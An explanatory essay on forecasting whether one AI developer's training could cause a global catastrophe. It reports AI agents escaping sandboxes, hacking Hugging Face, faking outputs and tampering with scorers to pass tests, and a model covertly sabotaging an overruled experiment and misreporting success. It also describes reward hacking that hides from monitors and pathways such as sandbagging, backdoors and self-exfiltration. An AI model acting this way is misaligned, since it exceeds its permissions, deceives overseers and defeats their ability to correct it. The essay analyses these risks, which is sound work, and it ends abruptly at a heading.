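# Forecasting Whether One AI Developer's Model Training Could Cause a Global Catastrophe Within a Few Years

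## What it means for one developer's training to cause a catastrophe

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. People who study the risks of these models mostly ask how dangerous AI is as a whole. A narrower question is how likely the models trained by one company are to cause a global catastrophe, or contribute substantially to one, within about two to five years. A global catastrophe here means an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. The narrower question is more useful to anyone making a decision about one company, such as an employee deciding whether to stay or a board deciding whether to approve the next model.

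The leading models are already strong, though unevenly so. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model has solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's flagship could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what its user wanted.

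In this question, "training" means a developer's *training programme*, which is all the work it does to produce its frontier models, including testing and internal use. The definition is broad because a model can do damage before any customer uses it, after someone copies it, or through a later model it helped build.

### From raw data to public release

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which together determine its output for a given input. Pretraining sets the weights by running an enormous body of text through the model, having it guess each next fragment, and adjusting the weights to make the correct guess more probable. (Formally, this lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next.) The model picks up knowledge of chemistry and software because it helps with the guessing, without anyone writing rules about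 either subject into the file.

During pretraining, the model has almost no way to affect anything outside the training process. It has no tools, and its predictions are used only to adjust its weights. The engineers who run the computers have access to it, and anyone whose text ends up in the training data can influence it indirectly. It is hard to see how the model could cause harm directly at this stage, but this is when it acquires dangerous knowledge, and from this stage on its weights can be stolen.

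Reinforcement learning then trains the text predictor to carry out tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a human rater or another model) scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributes much of the recent progress to this kind of refinement after pretraining, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*.

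In many of the tasks, the model operates a computer with files, a command line and perhaps a browser. It does this inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment meant to stop its actions from affecting anything else. If the sandbox has a gap, the model can affect outside systems while it is still in training. Scoring poses a slower danger, because graders reward what they can measure, which may differ from what the developer wanted, and whatever the model learns this way stays in its weights.

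Many people have access to models at this point, because developers pay contractors to converse with them and rate the answers. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, separate programs that filter out help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A Russian-language account, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), attributes this to a setting that Anthropic intended only for its own staff. The setting switched off both the blocking and the logging on platforms that some 50,000 vetted contractors used. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clear malicious use. A *risk report* is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its current models pose. Anthropic's report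 of February 2026 had not counted those platforms as a possible source of risk.

Evaluation overlaps with all this. The developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves, and invites some outsiders to do the same. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems) and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testers sometimes switch the safeguards off to find out what the underlying model can do. Evaluation can therefore put a model in its least restrained form where it could reach other people's computers. This happened in the incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where a misconfigured test environment left Claude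 models with access to the internet.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that trained it, often before public release and sometimes without one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2", apparently more powerful than the best model it then sold, which it did not plan to release at all. Only employees can use such a model, but the model itself can have access to a great deal, potentially including the code that trains and monitors other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, claims that the kinds of misalignment the company already knows about, or that appear only in particular contexts, are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*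 also covers internal models, requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Once a model is publicly released, anyone with an account can use it, and it can act on whatever its users connect it to, such as a codebase, an inbox or a company's customer records. The developer then depends on filtering requests and deciding who gets which level of access. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, and when its classifiers catch a high-risk request in cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is available mainly to vetted organisations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if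 any one of them fails, the damage is limited.

A model's weights can be stolen at any stage after pretraining begins. The classifiers run separately on the developer's machines, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them, and can then retrain the model to remove its remaining refusals. The Decoder reported in 2023 that OpenAI had set up a team whose founding questions included how malicious actors could use stolen weights. A weaker form of copying, *distillation*, requires no break-in because it trains a second model on the outputs of the first. Help Net Security reported that, according to Anthropic, distillation is happening at industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

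A model can also do harm through its successors. Developers use current models to write training code, generate training data and grade other models' attempts, so a flaw or hidden aim in one model could pass into the next. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed poisoning future models' training data as one of eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A forecast that covered only today's models would leave out harm through successors, which is a large omission when the forecast spans several years.

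### Misuse and misalignment

At nearly all of these stages, either a person or the model could start the harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides experts' worries the same way, into humans using powerful AI as a weapon and humans losing control of it.

*Misuse* means that people deliberately use a model to cause harm. For example, someone who wants to start an epidemic might ask a model how to make a virus spread more easily, and a model that answered would be doing what its user asked. In real cases, the user's motive is seldom clear. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work can also serve vaccine research, but Anthropic was suspicious partly because the experiments were to take place at a military research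 institute.

*Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developer did not intend and would not accept. Nobody need wish any harm. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping, and in 3.1% of them it used credentials or files that lay outside. The person who sets such a task wants it done, just not like that. (It is a small transgression, in a test built to provoke it. The path from there to hundreds of millions of deaths needs a good many further steps.)

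In a practice report on misalignment risk for Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) separate human misuse from risks "that initiate from the model's own behavior". A forecaster has to keep the two apart because they require different evidence. The risk from misuse depends on how many people want to do something terrible, whether they can get access to the model, what the safeguards catch, and how much the model adds to what they could do without it. The risk from misalignment depends on what the model tends to do when it has the opportunity, and on whether anyone would notice in time. Some cases involve both. For example, a person inside the company could deliberately train a hidden aim into a model, which Anthropic treats in its August report as "deliberately engineered misalignment". A forecaster who adds a misuse estimate to a misalignment estimate should count that case only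 once.

### Probability over a period, and hazard rate

Forecasts of this sort come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A probability over a period is the chance that the event happens at some point between two dates. A *hazard rate* is the probability that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. To get from the second to the first, multiply together the chances of getting through each year and subtract the result from one. With the same hazard rate *h* in each of *n* years:

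P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the rate were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe would be 0.999⁴, or about 0.99601, so P would be about 0.00399, or 0.4%. Adding 0.1% four times gives practically the same answer, as it does for any small rate over a few years. With large rates, addition overshoots, because an event can first happen in the second year only if it didn't happen in the first.

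If the hazard rate changes from year to year, the same method works with each year's own rate in the product, and the result is still close to the sum of the rates when they are small. A risk of "0.4% over four years" could therefore be constant, or it could be almost zero now and fall almost entirely in the final year. Because models are changing so fast, these two cases would call for very different decisions this year.

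### Why this forecast is hard

No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so forecasters have no base rate to start from. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has given a figure for the probability of AI doom, but according to Axios he also said of people who give such figures, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." A few years without a catastrophe would also do little to show which forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over the next four years at 0.4% and another puts it at 4% (both numbers are invented), and no catastrophe occurs. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.996 and the second 0.96, so the result favours the first by a ratio of only about 1.04 to 1, even though their risk estimates differ tenfold.

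The systems also change within months. Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, and by 9 November it had released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists six more models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in the ten days beginning with the Mythos 5.2 release. Behaviour changes along with ability. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A forecast based on Mythos 5 would have been much too high, and the next change in training may not lower the rate again.

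Training logs, transcripts of internal use and results on unreleased models belong to the company under assessment, which decides what outsiders see. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR has had closer access at other times. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Even with such access, the public may not see the findings. When METR later studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as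 Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's own view is incomplete too. It took the company eleven months to find the gap in its contractor platforms. In its risk report, Anthropic raised the possibility that its models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe and could deliberately underperform on them, as Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore reflect better recognition of the test, and outsiders cannot work out how much from the published figures.

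## Writing a forecasting question that can be answered

Forecasters outside a company cannot make it publish its logs, but they can define their question precisely. Many questions about AI catastrophe are ambiguous, including the one in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), which covers the next ten years. Suppose a terrorist group asks a chatbot for help and releases a virus that kills two million people. One forecaster would say that AI caused this and another that the terrorists did. The two could agree on everything that will happen and still give very different probabilities.

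### How much harm counts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

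Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a March 2026 amendment adopted California's definition almost word for word, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also says that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. Without that rule, a model could count as having caused a disaster just because investors' fear of it lowered share prices.

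OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar figures, but it mentions only deaths, while the laws also include serious injuries. OpenAI warns there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who reads that a developer considers its catastrophic risk low therefore has to check which definition the developer used.

Surveys use different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined a *major harm event* as one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is a hundred times the laws' dollar threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a survey by MIT researchers the same month defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

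A low threshold is useful because events may cross it within a few years, so forecasters can find out how accurate they were. But an event that kills 50 people is a poor guide to one that kills 800 million, 16 million times as many. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a major harm event a 62% chance by 2050 but an AI-related global catastrophe only a 5% chance by then, even assuming rapid AI progress.

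The institute defines a global catastrophe as the loss of over a tenth of the population within five years, which is closer to what worries most people about AI. Read literally, this definition includes people who die of old age. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, which adds up to nearly 4% of the population over five years, so an event that killed a little over 6% would push the total past 10%. A careful question counts only the deaths that the event caused.

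Extinction needs no such accounting, and it matters most to anyone whose main concern is future generations. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, defined it as a human population below 5,000 at any time before 2100. (Five thousand scattered people might conceivably recover, but the figure spares everyone the job of looking for the last survivor.)

### How closely the model has to be involved

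The narrowest common wording is "directly caused by". On the prediction market Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* requires the incident to be a direct consequence of an AI's decisions, actions or output, and not to have happened without the AI. The crash of an aircraft with an AI pilot could count. A clarification in the comments says a disaster would count if a human simply told an AI to bring it about, but not if the AI served as a "research assistant". This wording suits a model that acts on its own, but it leaves out much of biological misuse, where a person does the planning and the model helps with the hard parts.

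"Substantially enabled by" includes those cases, but it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the attackers could have got the same help from a rival company's model. Removing either model alone would not have stopped the attack, so neither would count as having enabled it. California's law avoids this problem by excluding information only if it is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). A forecasting question can avoid it too, by comparing the event with what would have happened if the attackers had no frontier model from any developer, and leaving each developer's share of the cause for a separate step.

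The wording "contributes significantly to later" catastrophes is much broader. Suppose people use a model to write false claims about vaccines, vaccination rates fall, and years later a natural epidemic kills more people than it otherwise would have. The model contributed, arguably significantly. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. If they are right, this wording turns a question about AI into one about whether any global catastrophe will happen. It does cover slow harm, such as a flaw that one model passes to its successor, but a question can name that kind of harm explicitly.

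Other wordings fall between these. McCaslin and colleagues required AI to be "a proximate cause". One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* is whether a catastrophe would be due to an AI "failure-mode", which on a natural reading excludes a terrorist's use of a model that works perfectly. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes what appears to be the same catastrophe as both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related", so a reader cannot tell from it which events the forecasters had in mind.

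### Which models count

A question about "the lab's next model" is too narrow for most decisions about a company, because it leaves out the company's existing models and those it will train later. California's definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage matters because someone could steal the stored weights. The law also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the frontier-model threshold, so a developer cannot restart the count when it retrains a model.

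A question about a training programme should count catastrophes caused with weights that were stolen or that the company published for anyone to use, since those weights would not exist if the company had not trained the model. It must also count modified copies, or it would miss cases where someone removed the safeguards. Successor models count if the developer trains them before the forecast period ends.

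Distilled copies are harder to classify, because a rival that trains its model on this developer's outputs gets some of the model's abilities from them and develops the rest itself. One workable rule is to count such a copy only if the ability that enabled the harm came mainly from the original.

### When the harm has to happen

"Within four years" could refer to the training, the first harm or the last death. An epidemic that starts in the final month would kill most of its victims after the deadline, and a five-year count of deaths does not fit inside a four-year window. The simplest fix is to require the harm to begin inside the window and then count deaths for a fixed period. The drawback is that judges may have to wait years to declare a no, although they can declare a yes as soon as the harm crosses the threshold.

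Suppose a model plants hidden access in other companies' computers in 2029 and uses it to do damage in 2033. If harm begins with the first death or damage, a forecast to the end of 2030 leaves this case out, even though it may be too late to prevent the damage by then. A question could instead count harm from the moment people lost the ability to prevent it, but it may be impossible to date that moment, even afterwards. The first death or damage is therefore the better rule for a question that someone has to settle, although the forecast then omits harm that becomes unavoidable before the deadline but occurs after it.

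The question must also specify whether harm from separate incidents is added together. The $1 billion question on Manifold counts only a single event. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* combines deadly incidents from different AI systems if they occur within 365 days. A commenter on a third Manifold question described AI medical assistants whose errors kill more than 100 people over months or years. Many readers would not call that a catastrophe, but a death count with no rule about combining incidents would include it.

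### Who decides, and why nobody can win a bet on extinction

A rule is easiest to apply when it depends on a public fact, even if the result looks odd. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Many people would say the suspension was the sort of event the question was about, but the wording made the answer clear.

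Official incident reports will not settle a question about one developer. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the law requires it to anonymise and aggregate the information, and exempts the individual reports from public-records requests. New York's yearly reports, which start in 2028, will also anonymise incidents. Someone therefore has to judge the outcome, and *Long list of AI questions* uses a "resolution council", whose best estimate settles the question.

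Another method is to ask forecasters what a later panel will say. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each of several scenarios of AI progress in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the answers are not probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects the panellists to agree afterwards on whether it happened. She then expects the share choosing "rapid" to be close to either 0% or 100%. She might answer 0%, as the likelier of the two, or 30%, as the average, and a reader could not tell which she had done. The institute later revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the panel.

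Judges also need a rule for unclear evidence. It is better to have them decide whether a yes is more likely than not, instead of cancelling the question. A year in which nothing happens is never unclear, so only events that look at least somewhat like a yes would get cancelled, which would make the risk seem lower than it is.

If humanity died out, no judges or forecasters would be left. Suppose a contract costs five cents and pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2030. In every future in which the traders are alive to use money, the buyer loses five cents to the seller. Traders who care only about their own winnings would therefore push the price towards zero, whatever they believed about extinction.

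Scoring forecasts has the same problem. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises a forecaster by the squared distance between the stated probability *r* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster's reported probability of extinction, r, equals the probability she believes, p. But nobody can impose the penalty for a low forecast after extinction. That leaves only the term for survival, (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r = 0, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering zero even if she thinks extinction is likely.

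This problem has only partial solutions. Two people can bet if the sceptic pays first and is repaid a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline. A market can close early and let traders profit from changes in the price, but they are then forecasting one another's opinions. McCaslin and colleagues instead asked about earlier events, interviewing 24 people about what would change their minds on extinction and turning the answers into 75 questions that someone could settle, such as whether AI systems in some country would freeze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for over a year.

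Eight *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, then judged how much they would learn from the answers. The most informative question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% on a scale where 100% means learning whether AI will cause extinction. The sample is small, but the score suggests that most of the uncertainty would remain even with good early indicators. A forecaster can still put a probability of extinction on record, but without a reward.

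### Three questions in place of one

Three questions with the same rules can replace "Could this lab's next model destroy the world?" The first death or damage must occur between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, and all deaths and damage from the same connected chain of events over the five years from that point count together. The questions cover the developer's existing models and any it trains before the window closes, including stolen weights and modified copies. An event counts only if it probably would not have happened, or would have stayed below the threshold, if no frontier model had been involved. Three judges with no ties to the developer decide on the balance of the evidence and publish their reasons.

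1. **Major harm event.** Will such an event kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage, leaving aside share prices?
2. **Global catastrophe.** Will such an event kill more than 10% of the people alive when it began?
3. **Extinction.** Will such an event reduce the human population below 5,000?

Any event that gives a yes to the third question also gives a yes to the other two, so the probabilities can only stay level or fall down the list. This holds because the rules are identical. If the first question counted deaths for only one year, a slow catastrophe could be a yes to the second and a no to the first. The nesting also lets a forecaster work in steps:

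P(extinction) = P(major harm) × P(catastrophe, given major harm) × P(extinction, given catastrophe)

With invented inputs of 10%, 1% and 5%, the result is 0.005%. Someone who disagrees can say which input they think is wrong.

Suppose a small group has spent a year failing to make a virus spread more easily. It then succeeds with help from a stolen copy of the developer's model, and releases the virus in November 2030. Thirty people die by the end of that year, and the total reaches 40,000 by 2033 (all figures are invented). The answer to the first question is yes, provided the judges accept that the group would probably have kept failing without the model. The answer to the second is no, by a wide margin. If the first question had said "directly caused by", or counted only deaths before the end of 2030, its answer would also have been no. The judges would have most trouble finding evidence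 of what the model contributed. If the group had used the developer's own service, the developer might have the transcripts, but a stolen copy may leave no record, and the best evidence would then be the group's year of failure without the model.

A war is harder to classify. Suppose a government's staff ask the model whether a neighbouring country would retaliate after a limited strike. The model confidently answers no, the leader orders the strike, and the war that follows kills 200,000 people. Manifold's question about rogue AI excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool or assistant, and gives war as its example. California's definition would probably exclude this war too, because the model didn't help to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, and it didn't commit a crime unsupervised or evade anyone's control. The wording "contributes significantly to later"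 would easily include it.

Under the rules above, the judges would have to decide whether the leader would have attacked without the model's approval. A leader who wants a war can usually find an adviser who approves, so the judges would often find that the attack would have happened anyway and resolve the question as no. They would resolve it as yes if the records showed that the leader was undecided and the model's answer settled the matter. If the war turned nuclear and killed a billion people, the answer to the second question could depend on the minutes of a single meeting.

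The war involves neither misuse nor misalignment, because the model gave a wrong answer to the people it was meant to serve. A forecaster who only adds a misuse estimate to a misalignment estimate would leave this war out, even though all three questions could count it. Leaving out such errors could matter, because the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

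## How a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe

Misalignment can cause a global catastrophe only if six things go wrong in turn. Training rewards a disposition that the developer did not intend, and the developer's tests miss it. The model then gains access to something important and acts on that disposition. Nobody stops it in time, and the harm grows until it has killed hundreds of millions of people.

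A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of these links, as with the three nested questions, but has to estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier links have already happened. For example, if the tests missed a disposition because the model recognises tests, monitoring may miss it too, for much the same reason. A forecaster who used the rate at which monitors catch ordinary misbehaviour would therefore underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

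Honest mistakes that lead directly to catastrophe, such as bad advice that starts a war, are not part of the chain, but an honest mistake can start the chain if it produces a misaligned model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), likes this definition but relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model could be careless when it starts up other agents or trains a new model, and the result could be misaligned even though the carelessness itself was not.

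### What training leaves behind

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a task is impossible as written but its grader is easy to fool, a model can get a high score by cheating but gets nothing for honestly giving up. This route to catastrophe also requires the habit of cheating to carry over from training tasks to other settings, and it is less obvious that it would.

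Anthropic tested this by deliberately training an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase reward, in an experiment that Mowshowitz describes. When the resulting model could identify a score or a grader, it often maximised its score by any means available, even in kinds of task it had not trained on. When the researchers told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. It still appeared well behaved when it could not see a score. The habit therefore spread, but only to settings that resembled the ones it came from. This makes it less of a concern for a customer who wants help with a letter than for AI research, where much of the work consists of running experiments to raise a score.

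Even finding the cause of a fault is hard in a real product. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside computers during a test, Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of its faulty reasoning and found no single cause. Similar reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably did not reward it directly. More alignment training made it rarer. A developer can evidently reduce a fault without knowing its cause, but it then has little basis for predicting whether the next model will have the same fault.

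### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Whether tests miss a misaligned disposition depends largely on how often it appears. Anthropic calls misalignment *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should be noticed during training or testing, and *context-dependent* if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 100 situations, and a tester tries 1,000 situations picked at random (all numbers here are invented). The chance that the tester sees no misbehavior is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the model misbehaves in only one in a million situations, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, yet the model would misbehave about 100 times in 100 million uses.

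This calculation assumes that the trigger is unrelated to testing. Mowshowitz points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested, in which case more tests would not help because the trigger would never occur in them. The trigger could also be the prospect of a large gain. Such a fault would occur only when the stakes are high, unlike a random fault, which would mostly occur when little is at stake. He suspects that context-dependent misalignment might be the more dangerous of the two kinds, and Anthropic is less confident that it has ruled this kind out.

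Test designers can easily overlook some contexts. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ordinary research tasks and saw no spontaneous sabotage. The testers also started the model partway through tasks in which sabotage was already under way, and it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, covertly in most of those cases. Tests that always started at the beginning of a task would have missed this behavior.

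Anthropic's tests missed what Mythos 5 later did on the open internet. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain.

### Access and the eight pathways

A model is most likely to get access it could use to do serious harm through internal deployment. The company grants that access on purpose, so this step on the path to catastrophe requires the fewest failures. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the code review inside Anthropic, and he lists among its disclosures a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

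Anthropic names eight pathways by which a misaligned model with such access could make a catastrophe more likely. They fall into four pairs:

- A model could hold back effort across a broad range of safety research, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, or it could undermine particular pieces of that research.
- It could plant backdoors in code for a future misaligned model to use, or poison the data on which that future model will train.
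- It could copy its own weights to outside computers and operate from there, or keep a hidden copy of itself running inside the company.
- It could undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

Anthropic treats the two kinds of escape, to outside computers or into a hidden copy inside the company, as the most likely sources of irreversible harm. A company can remove a backdoor it finds, or discard poisoned data and train again, but it cannot recall weights from a computer it doesn't control. A hidden copy inside the company could use its time there to make itself hard to remove. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and he sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2, the company's unreleased internal model, would be harmless. Some harmful government decisions can be reversed,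 as when a legislature repeals a bad law, but a missile launch cannot.

Even reversible damage lasts until somebody notices it. Diffuse sandbagging is especially hard to notice because a model that is deliberately underperforming looks much like one that lacks the ability. The damage from backdoors and poisoned data could appear in a successor model that its developer has tested separately and found sound.

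The best experimental evidence that a model might misuse its access comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models in a simulated AI company. Each model played a research agent that had objected to an experiment because the experiment would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent, and the project lead had overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. In one run it secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, reported a success, and admitted the change only when the lead asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models never hid one in a combined 200 runs, although all of them sometimes intervened openly.

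This is a small-scale example of the targeted undermining of research, and the motive was closer to conscience than to ambition. It was a simulation, and Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates do not carry over to real companies. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

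### Whether anyone would stop it in time

To stop a misaligned model, somebody has to notice what it is doing, understand it, and act before the damage is done. At Anthropic, other AI models monitor much of the company's internal AI use and flag suspicious activity. A second stage discards false alarms, and researchers then review about 50 of the remaining cases a week. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that on two measures it also discards most of the true alarms. This may not matter much if it discards true alarms at random, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly will eventually be caught. But the same misbehaviour could escape review every time if the discarded alarms follow a pattern.

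The incidents of 2026 put this link, and the ones before it, to a less artificial test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, the models got online and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

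METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices to read the transcripts. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Seven hundred of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents apparently had a petty motive, which was to cheat their way to a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked out a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days making their work look legitimate because they mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some ended their own runs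 to gather information for the others. Redwood Research found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

The agents faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. The agents also tried and failed to alter the record of what they had done. Greenblatt adds that this behavior only rarely seemed intended to deceive people and was aimed at the scorer.

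The agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, so OpenAI had plenty of time to notice it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs, or failed to act on them, while its models were breaking out of their test environments.

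The incident therefore shows, on a small scale, that every link up to late detection is possible. A disposition to cheat survived training and persisted for weeks, the agents gained access that OpenAI never meant them to have, they used it, and nobody stopped them before they had broken into another company. The incident does not show whether they would have done anything similar in a task that did not involve hacking, or whether they would have resisted a shutdown. There is also less outside evidence about why nobody stopped them. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, mostly during a single week, and excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, so outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI for information about those safeguards.

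### Anthropic's breaches

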